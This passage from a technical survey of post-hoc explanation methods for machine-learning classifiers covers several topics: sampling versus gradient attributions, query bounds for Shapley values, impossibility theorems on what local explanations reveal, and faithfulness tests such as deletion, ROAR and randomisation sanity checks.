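The toy classifier shows where the factor comes from. SmoothGrad gives x3 exactly 0 on every copy. C-LIME estimates x3's effect from the scores, and with n copies that estimate is typically off by about σ/√n. Every further irrelevant feature adds an error of the same size. When n is large, the expected total squared error is about 2σ²/n for SmoothGrad and (d + 4)σ²/n for C-LIME. To reach the same error, C-LIME needs 3.5 times as many copies as SmoothGrad with three features, and 52 times as many with 100 features.

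Both general formulas give worst-case guarantees, and far fewer copies may be enough in practice. Agarwal and colleagues tested small neural networks on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping, and the two methods gave nearly the same explanations after about 100 copies. Fewer copies were enough when σ was smaller, although the guarantee for C-LIME gets worse as σ approaches zero. This is probably because a smooth model is almost linear over a small area, so a linear surrogate fits it well. The tests had at most 15 features, so they are weak evidence about photographs. In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2023) estimated gradient-like explanations for images from queries alone and reported results competitive with those of methods that have full access to the model.

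### Why RISE can manage with 8,000 masks

RISE explains a photograph of 50,176 pixels with at most 8,000 masks. A regression could not assign a unique slope to every pixel from so few scores. RISE avoids this problem because its coarse grid has only 49 cells.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. With 8,000 masks and p = 0.5, about 4,000 masks keep a given cell and 4,000 remove it. Suppose the scores vary from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the slope, leaving aside the enlarging and shifting, is then

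0.2 × √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ 0.0045

A cell that changes the score by 0.05 on average is easy to detect, since its effect is 11 times the standard error. An effect of 0.005 would be hard to tell from noise, and measuring it with the same relative precision would take 100 times as many masks.

Masking single pixels would not increase this standard error if the scores varied by the same amount, but each pixel's effect would be much smaller. A cell contains 1,024 pixels, so an effect of 0.05 divided evenly among them is about 0.00005 per pixel. Measuring that with the same relative precision would take more than eight billion masks. Coarse cells make the effects large enough to detect but lose fine detail, and the random shifts cannot recover the separate effect of each pixel.

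### Query bounds for Shapley values

The number of queries needed to estimate Shapley values grows much more slowly than the number of possible masks. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, proved that the required number is at most proportional to

d / ε² × ln(1 / δ)

as long as the scores stay within fixed limits. Here ε is again the error of the whole explanation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Earlier bounds had a factor of ln(d/δ) (Li and Yu, 2024) or 1/δ (Chen and colleagues, 2025) in place of ln(1/δ). For 49 features and a 1% chance of failure, these factors are 8.5 and 100, compared with 4.6 for the new bound. The constants differ, so the figures show only how the bounds grow. Li and colleagues obtained the improvement by bounding the error of the whole list of values at once, instead of adding up the chances of failure for each feature.

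For independent masks, they give the constants too. If no score is larger than 1 in size, it is enough to use

4d × ln(2 / δ) / (ε² × min(p, 1 − p)²)

queries. This bound is for an estimator of the slopes K_i − R_i, which at p = 0.5 are the Banzhaf values. With 49 cells and 8,000 masks, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the total error is below 0.60, or about 0.086 per cell. That is much larger than the standard error of 0.0045 calculated above, mainly because the guarantee has to cover even the least favourable model. Someone who wants a realistic margin of error should therefore estimate it from the spread of the observed scores.

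The factor d in these bounds is also easy to misread because the permitted error per feature depends on the number of features. Shapley values have to add up to the change in the score, so when thousands of features share a score of at most 1, most of the values are far below 0.01, and the permitted error has to shrink as well. If an error of 0.01 per feature were acceptable for any number of features, the permitted total error would grow with √d, and the factor would cancel out.

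Choosing the masks well reduces the number of model evaluations needed. A common technique is to follow each mask with its complement, which keeps only the features that the first one removed. Li and colleagues proved that this reduces the average squared error whenever the scores never change sign, as with probabilities. For scores that can be positive or negative, it sometimes increases the error.

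When features interact at most two at a time, pairing each mask with its complement makes KernelSHAP exact, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved that any d − 1 linearly independent masks and their complements are enough. In the toy case, these masks can be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with complements (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). All four score 0, and the full input scores 1. For each pair, KernelSHAP averages the score with only one feature present, 0, and the score lost by removing that feature from the full input, 1. This gives 0.5 each to x1 and x2, which leaves 0 for x3. Mayer and Wüthrich also found that KernelSHAP was more accurate than PermutationSHAP for the same number of queries in a test with ten features, because PermutationSHAP needs 20 queries for each pair of feature orders, while KernelSHAP needs only two for each pair of masks.

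Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* why estimators that look different often have similar errors. Many of them behave as if they fitted a simple surrogate, took its exact attributions and then used the sampled scores to correct for what the surrogate missed. The main part of the error depends on how the estimator chooses its masks and on how much of the score the surrogate fails to explain. Liu and colleagues proved that this description becomes accurate once the number of queries is on the order of d × (ln d)⁴ for KernelSHAP, or d × (ln d)² for LeverageSHAP, a variant that samples every mask size equally often. A better surrogate can therefore reduce the number of queries needed without changing the values being estimated.

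Sampling can still require many queries. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used 1,000 queries per feature for most datasets and 20 per feature for one with 3,072 features. At that rate, one explanation for the 3,072-feature dataset takes 61,440 queries, or about 17 hours at a limit of 60 queries a minute.

### Eight methods that fit a straight line

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight common methods, including SmoothGrad and C-LIME, all fit a linear model to the black box near one input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs used for the fit, and in their loss, which measures how badly the linear model fits. Some methods match the black box's scores, and others match its gradients. The table also includes the results for the toy classifier.

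| Method | Neighbourhood | What the line has to match | Toy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients | (1, 1, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Gradients | (1, 1, 0) |
| C-LIME | Input plus normal noise | Scores | (1, 1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number very close to 1 | Gradients | (1, 1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
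| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Drops in score | (1, 1, 0) |
| LIME | Random masks, with more weight near the full input | Scores | Between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0) |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, with more weight on nearly full and nearly empty ones | Scores | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Integrated Gradients agrees with Shapley values on the toy classifier, while the plain gradient does not, because the two gradient methods use different neighbourhoods. The effect of x1 depends entirely on x2. The plain gradient measures this effect only at the input, where x2 is 1, while Integrated Gradients measures it along the path from the baseline, where x2 averages 0.5.

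Shapley values also cover the whole range from the baseline to the input, but with masks. In the general formula used by Li and colleagues, a Shapley value is the average of the slope K_i − R_i over every probability p from 0 to 1. In the toy case, the slope for x1 is p, which averages 0.5. For a product, halving x2 has the same average effect as keeping it half the time. The two operations differ for some models, which is why Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different results for a model that returns the smaller of two features.

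Part of the disagreement between methods is only a difference in units, because some report slopes and others report slopes multiplied by the input. Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model that predicted countries' life expectancy. SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

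The same two groups appeared in explanations of a neural network's predictions for 100 cases from this dataset. SmoothGrad's explanations were close to the plain gradients, while those from Integrated Gradients were closer to LIME's and KernelSHAP's. Whether a method used gradients or queries was therefore a poor predictor of which explanations would agree.

Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights when the model is linear. This is a sensible check for someone who wants to predict the effect of a change, but an applicant who asks how much income contributed to a score needs the weight multiplied by their income. Users must also still choose a neighbourhood, because no single explanation can be accurate in all of them.

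The choice of attribution method matters less for nearly linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a smooth enough model, any attribution that meets standard conditions, including completeness, equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero when the model is linear. In the toy case, the interaction between x1 and x2 produces a remainder equal to the difference between the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0) and gradient times input (1, 1, 0).

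### Why Grad-CAM falls outside

Grad-CAM doesn't fit this framework. Han and colleagues require that a method can recover the model if the model is linear, and they class Grad-CAM among the methods whose output can be independent of the model they explain. One reason is that Grad-CAM differentiates the raw class scores. A network usually turns these scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if that amount depends on the image, it changes the gradients and can change the heatmap.

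Grad-CAM also depends on the network's internal feature maps. Two networks could return identical probabilities for every possible picture and still have different feature maps, and so different heatmaps. No number of queries could tell these networks apart, so sampling cannot in general reproduce a Grad-CAM map. Sampling can stand in for a gradient method when the explanation depends only on how the output varies with the input.

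## Mathematical results: what a local explanation cannot reveal

An explanation summarises a model in a few numbers or a single example, so many different models can have the same explanation. This is a problem only when those models disagree on the question a person is asking, for example when a higher income would raise the person's score under one model and lower it under another.

### No surrogate fits every neighbourhood

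People often use an attribution to make predictions. If a linear surrogate gives income a weight of 0.01 per $1,000, a reader will expect a raise of $10,000 to add 0.1 to the score. Han and colleagues, who showed that eight common attribution methods each fit a linear surrogate in some neighbourhood, also proved a limit on such surrogates, the "no free lunch theorem". It uses the distance between the model f and the whole class of surrogates:

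d = min over surrogates g of [ max over inputs x of error(f, g, x) ]

The quantity d is the smallest maximum error that any surrogate can have over all inputs. The theorem is that however well a surrogate fits its own neighbourhood of an input, that input has another neighbourhood where the surrogate's maximum error is at least d.

The proof starts with the input where the surrogate's error is largest, which is at least d by the definition of d. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the explained input to that input. The argument works for any model and any kind of surrogate.

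In the toy case, suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1. The best linear surrogate for x1 × x2 is (x1 + x2)/2 − 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 when x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. No linear formula has a smaller maximum error, so d = 0.25. The plain gradient at (1, 1, 1) gives a surrogate that is nearly exact close to that input but wrong by 1 when x1 and x2 are both 0.

If the model is linear, d is 0 and one surrogate can fit everywhere. But the right kind of surrogate is not enough if the method queries the wrong inputs. Han and colleagues give an example with sine waves. Suppose the score is sin(πx), the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The score is 0 at both points, so a method that only switches the feature on and off finds no effect, although the score reaches 1 halfway between them.

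The theorem is modest because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be irrelevant. An applicant who asks about a small raise loses nothing if the explanation fails for millionaires. But the theorem does mean that any claim that an explanation of a non-linear model is accurate must specify where. In one experiment, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best, so the ranking of the methods depended on the test.

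The theorem covers sampling and gradient methods that fit a surrogate. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, anchors or counterfactuals.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

An attribution can also fail in the neighbourhood that a person cares about. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can show how the score responds when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Its theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness, with scores averaged if there are several baselines, and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties.

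Suppose three models score loan applicants by income alone. The applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is an income of $10,000.

| Model | Score at $10,000 | At $40,000 | At $50,000 | At $60,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline's. Income therefore gets the same attribution under models A and B, although a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C behave identically between $40,000 and $60,000, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

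The general proof uses the same idea. Near the input, the model can behave in any way. Further out, one can adjust its slope until the average score over the baselines produces any desired attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. The proof assumes that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions built this way. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second condition.

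Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on a statistical test. Suppose a person uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Let the specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model, and the sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the score, nor does an attribution of zero guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

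This theorem limits what people can conclude from attribution methods that have two particular properties. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.

"No better than chance" also refers to the worst case, so a rule that gave the right answer for 99% of models would still fail the test. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore calculated an average for a simple family of models, a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a certain range of baselines, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope between a quarter and half of the time. When n = 2, the error rate was 29–31%, hardly better than the 31% from always answering "falling".

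They found similar problems in trained networks. On five tabular datasets and three image datasets, they tested whether attributions could predict how the score responded when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests are weak evidence against heatmaps, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region.

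The theorem applies to some sampling and gradient methods, such as KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not to LIME, SmoothGrad or plain gradients, which are not complete. A plain gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change, but how small depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient alone.

The theorem also does not limit what someone can learn from queries. Anyone who can query models A and B can enter an income of $60,000 and see the difference. A method loses this information when it condenses its queries into one number per feature. But direct testing takes many more queries when many features vary together. Suppose the score never changes by more than the input does, and an auditor wants a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the input can move the score by 1%. A dozen queries are enough for one feature, but Bilodeau and colleagues put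 the number at roughly 20,000 for ten features at once.

### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study the broader question of how much an explanation of one decision reveals about the model's other decisions. They start with the set of all models a person considers possible. Seeing the score for one input narrows this set to the models that give that score, and seeing the explanation narrows it further to those that would also have that explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex.

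Their measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well a set of models can fit random labels. Draw n inputs from the data, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and choose the model in the set whose scores match the labels best:

R = E[ max over models g of (1/n) × Σ label_i × g(x_i) ]

If scores run from −1 to 1, a set that can match every possible labelling has a complexity of 1. A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because that model's agreements and disagreements with the coin tosses cancel out on average.

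This standard differs from faithfulness, because an explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but rules out no models. Other explanations rule out only a few unusual models. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a zero gradient excludes only the trees that split exactly at the input.

If a person knows that a model is linear, its score and gradient at one input determine it completely, and the complexity falls to 0. But if the model may also have tiny ripples, which can change the slope greatly while barely changing the score, the gradient is no longer informative. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are also uninformative over all differentiable functions. We can bend the function that best fits the random labels very close to the explained input, so that it has the required gradient there. The bent region can be small enough to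 contain none of the n labelled inputs, so the function fits the labels as well as before.

Although SHAP averages over a wide range of inputs, interventional Shapley values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. When features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share such a value. A deep decision tree can put each labelled input in its own tiny region and use the remaining space to produce the required Shapley values. SHAP is therefore uninformative over trees of unlimited depth. This holds even if the model is a sum of separate trees, one per feature. Shapley values then measure each feature's contribution exactly, but only at the explained input's value, so the contribution of an income of $50,000 doesn't reveal what $50,001 would contribute.

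Anchors fail over deep trees for a similar reason. An anchor's rule allows some exceptions, and a deep tree can have them at any n inputs. A counterfactual adds only one more labelled point, which a flexible model can fit along with all the others.

### What restores the information

An explanation becomes informative if the person knows the model is simple enough, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee about a whole region. The table gives the main results. Günther and colleagues proved them in 2025, except for the SHAP guarantee, which they proved in a 2026 follow-up.

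| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over | Guarantee that makes it informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with bounded gradients and curvature | The gradient changes slowly within a stated distance, and gradients are bounded |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth | Shapley values stay nearly constant across a region |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth | The rule has no exceptions |
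| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions | No closer input changes the decision |

Curvature is how fast the gradient changes. If a score has a slope of 1 and the slope can't change by more than 2 per unit, the score must keep rising for at least half a unit. Limiting only the size of the gradient doesn't guarantee this, because the slope could still reverse right beside the input.

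A Lipschitz function has a maximum rate of change, L. If L = 2, the threshold is 0.5 and a counterfactual scores 0.4, then every input within 0.05 of the counterfactual is on the same side of the threshold. Without such a limit, the decision could switch back arbitrarily close to the counterfactual.

A guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one is also valuable. If (0.707, 0.707, 1) is guaranteed to be the nearest counterfactual to the toy input, then the classifier accepts every closer input. Most practical methods use ordinary searches, which can find the same point but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

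The 2026 follow-up, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, proposes giving people these guarantees in plain language. Günther, Szabados and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the counterfactual doesn't show whether the model would approve her at that age. An explanation card would state which changes leave the advice valid. In an example using a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to put 100 Deutschmarks into savings. It adds that the advice also holds for larger savings, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

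The follow-up's SHAP example uses a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to the one being examined, the Shapley value for age rose with age, which suggests that the model associates age with higher risk. But when the researchers changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased, because the other features' Shapley values also changed. Their card therefore also shows, for each of the 50 most similar patients, how much the predicted risk changes when only age varies. If the results differ widely, a doctor can see that the Shapley values are a poor guide to the effect of age.

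An outsider can run this test with queries alone, but no number of queries can prove that a region of continuous inputs contains no exceptions. A developer can sometimes prove this from the model's structure. In a decision tree, for example, all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score.

### How far the results reach

Trained models may be much simpler than the classes in these theorems. Researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, whose gradients may be informative. Someone who can only query a model cannot confirm that its curvature is low everywhere, so the developer would have to vouch for it.

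Günther and colleagues frame their 2025 paper around tabular data. Their proofs also cover images, which are lists of pixel values, but the paper doesn't examine what the proofs imply for image classifiers in practice. Most of the proofs assume continuous features. If a table contains only yes-or-no features, many applicants can have identical records, and a counterfactual then reveals the decision for everyone whose record matches it.

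The definition of "informative" is in some ways too strict. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 99%. For a new applicant drawn at random from those who satisfy the rule, there is a 99% chance that the model makes the same decision. That is useful to know, yet over deep trees the anchor counts as uninformative, because some possible tree could have its exceptions at whichever n inputs the test draws. Similarly, the Shapley values and the score together reveal the model's average score, but this doesn't reduce the complexity of the set. The claim by Günther and colleagues that people cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations is therefore stronger than their theorems support.

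In other ways the definition is too lenient, since any reduction in complexity counts, however small. A gradient is still technically informative under a very loose limit on curvature, even if it is reliable only over a tiny distance. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to measure how much information explanations provide to say which are useful in practice.

They also consider the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that explanation methods examine the model's behaviour at other inputs, so an explanation should reveal something about that behaviour. This reply is persuasive if a person wants to predict other decisions or detect discrimination. It matters less to an applicant who can make exactly the change a counterfactual describes, provided the lender keeps the same model.

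*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. It contrasts these results with those of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose proof relies on complex models. In the toy classifier, a single credit of 1 for the pair x1 and x2, given only when both are present, reproduces the scores for all eight masks, which separate credits for each feature cannot do.

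Correlated features also make it hard to rank features consistently across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. Suppose two equally accurate models predict default, one relying mainly on income and the other on a closely related measure of spending. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender replaces one with the other, even if every applicant gets the same decision.

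## Computational tests: which explanations reflect the model

Researchers use computational tests to measure how well explanations describe the networks that people actually train, which theorems about worst-case models do not establish. These tests usually have no right answer to compare with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew which features mattered to a network would not need to estimate them. Most tests therefore measure something related to faithfulness, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

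### Deletion, insertion and pointing

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE in three ways, one of which was the deletion score. To compute it, a program blacks out the pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the classifier, and repeats with the next group until the whole picture is black. It then plots the classifier's score for the original class against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve. If the classifier depends on the pixels that the map ranks highest, its score falls early and the area is small.

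The insertion score works in the opposite direction, starting with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. A good map makes the classifier's score rise early, which gives a large area under the curve.

Both tests are easy to run on the toy classifier f = x1 × x2, with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero.

| Ranking, most important first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
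|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The middle row mistakenly ranks the useless x3 above x2. The deletion score doesn't detect this because removing x1 already brings the classifier's score to 0, so the order of the other two makes no difference. The insertion score does detect it because the classifier's score rises only once both x1 and x2 have been inserted.

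The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the features. RISE's (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) scores the same as KernelSHAP's (0.5, 0.5, 0), although RISE gives x3 undeserved credit. A good score is therefore no evidence that the attribution values are right.

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The result is the percentage of hits, averaged over the object categories. The game tests agreement with people more than faithfulness to the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road under it. A map that correctly highlighted the road would count as a miss.

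### RISE's results in 2018

RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores for both networks that Petsiuk and colleagues tested on images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
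| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE had mixed results in the pointing game. On the VOC photographs, it hit the object 87.3% of the time with VGG16, against 80.0% for the best rival, a method that traces the class score backwards through the network. With ResNet50, RISE reached 88.9%, but CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, reached 90.6%. On COCO, a harder set of photographs, RISE led by about one percentage point with VGG16 and trailed CAM by about three with ResNet50. Every rival used the network's internals, so RISE did well to come close to them with queries alone.

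The comparison with LIME is less convincing because RISE used eight times as many samples as LIME for ResNet50 and four times as many for VGG16. On VGG16, RISE beat LIME in deletion by 0.0034, hardly more than the 0.0025 by which RISE's own result typically varied over three runs.

The deletion test blacks out parts of the picture, as RISE does when it builds its maps. This gives RISE an advantage regardless of what the classifier does with ordinary photographs. The insertion results, where RISE's lead was larger, are better evidence because that test starts from a blurred picture and RISE's masks don't blur.

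### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion also gives the classifier pictures unlike those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's failure therefore came from the pictures being unfamiliar, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of them.

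An alternative test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels of every training and test picture with the method under test, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains networks from scratch on the altered pictures. The more the networks' accuracy falls, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.

Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12.

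On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did little or no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient map. Two variants did far better than the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance across the noisy maps. The experiment didn't include RISE, LIME or KernelSHAP.

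ROAR has its own weaknesses. If two regions carry the same information, removing one doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network used only that one. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method always removes a bird-shaped patch from pictures of birds, the network can identify the class from the shape of the hole.

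A more basic problem is that ROAR measures what the pixels reveal about the correct label, which may differ from what the original model used. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an example in which the input is two random bits and the label always equals the first. If a model relies on the second bit, a faithful explanation ranks that bit highest. It gets the worst possible score, because the label is still fully predictable from the first bit after the second is removed. An explanation that always ranks the first bit highest, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score.

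The problem also appears with real pictures. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several gradient methods before running ROAR. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, because the blurring program has no access to the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing method improved it in 74. Results were similar for ROAD, a later test designed to correct some of ROAR's faults.

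Smooth maps probably score well on ROAR because they remove pixels in solid blocks. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels reached 71% accuracy, but only 28% when the missing half was one random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on a model. RISE's maps are smooth because its masks are, so a good ROAR score for RISE would need to be compared with the scores of equally smooth maps that don't depend on the model.

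### Randomising the network

A simpler check is whether an explanation changes when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output and working back. After each layer, they compared the new saliency map with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look different from the trained network's.

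Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly based on it, did too. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

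With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input and so partly reproduce the image. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, changed. When the comparison included signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could have mistaken the explanation of a random network for that of a trained one.

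In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks fitted over 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Failing these checks is strong evidence against using a method to find faults in a model. Passing them shows much less, because a program that drew new random dots for every network would also pass. RISE should pass easily too, since it builds its map from the model's scores and random weights change those scores, but Adebayo and colleagues tested only methods that use gradients. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies the weight test to models of time series, reports a finding by Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld that the test depends on the distribution of the inputs and so cannot by itself settle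 a comparison between methods.

### Tests with a known answer

Shapley values can be computed exactly, but this usually takes too much computation. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) found a way to do it for some neural networks where it was previously impractical. Their program, VeriSHAP, divides the masks into groups and calculates the lowest and highest score the network could give to any mask in a group. If these limits are far apart, it splits the group on another feature and repeats the calculation.

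The toy classifier shows why this can save so much work. If x1 is missing, the score is 0 for all four remaining masks, so there is no need to try them separately. If x1 is present, the score depends only on whether x2 is present, so the formula is linear. A single split on x1 therefore gives an exact result.

Dividing a picture of a handwritten digit into 64 squares gives more than 10^19 possible masks. VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values for a digit-reading network in 34 seconds because the network's score stayed constant over large groups of masks. For tables, it found exact values with up to 25 features. It limited each value to a range of plus or minus 10% of the network's output for one dataset with 60 features, but failed to find tight limits for three others with fewer features. VeriSHAP needs the network's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model, but developers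 can use it to check the estimators that outsiders rely on.

Boetius and colleagues tested how accurately KernelSHAP and several newer methods estimate Shapley values. LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR did well on some datasets and badly on others. These tests do not measure whether Shapley values answer the user's question.

For images, researchers can change one part of the picture and treat the measured effect on the model's score as the right answer. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) includes two such tests. The first uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which a program can replace a beak or a wing. The second divides each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and deletes one at a time. Both tests measure the rank correlation between a method's ordering of the parts and their ordering by measured effect, averaged over three networks.

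| Method | Needs | FunnyBirds | ImageNet patches | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, 9 stages | Queries | 0.41 | 0.38 | 66 |
| RISE, 512 masks | Queries | 0.30 | 0.18 | 217 |
| KernelSHAP, 512 masks | Queries | 0.30 | 0.45 | 216 |
| Integrated Gradients, 32 steps | Gradients | 0.27 | 0.24 | 29 |
| DeepLIFT | Internals | 0.20 | 0.34 | 3 |

RISE did better than the gradient methods on FunnyBirds and worse than all of them on ImageNet. Using 512 masks instead of 8,000 probably hurt RISE, because it makes the sampling error about four times as large.

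KernelSHAP had an unfair advantage in its winning result of 0.45 on ImageNet, as Lei You notes, because it queried the model with the same patch deletions that define the right answer. Occlusion, which measures how far the model's score falls when each patch is removed, already gets 0.37. Like occlusion, the test also misses the importance of parts that can substitute for each other.

DECAF needs only queries, but it uses a planned series of changes instead of random masks. It takes the original picture and a copy with one part removed, gradually reveals both from an uninformative state such as a blur, and compares their scores at each stage. A difference counts as evidence for the part if it is in the same direction as the difference between the fully revealed pictures. Using the intermediate stages raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.41 on FunnyBirds, but added only 0.007 on ImageNet.

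### When explanations disagree

Someone explaining a real model has no known correct explanation to check against, and may try several methods instead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one method's explanation and against it in another's.

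Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints and compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only those shared features that have the same rank in both.

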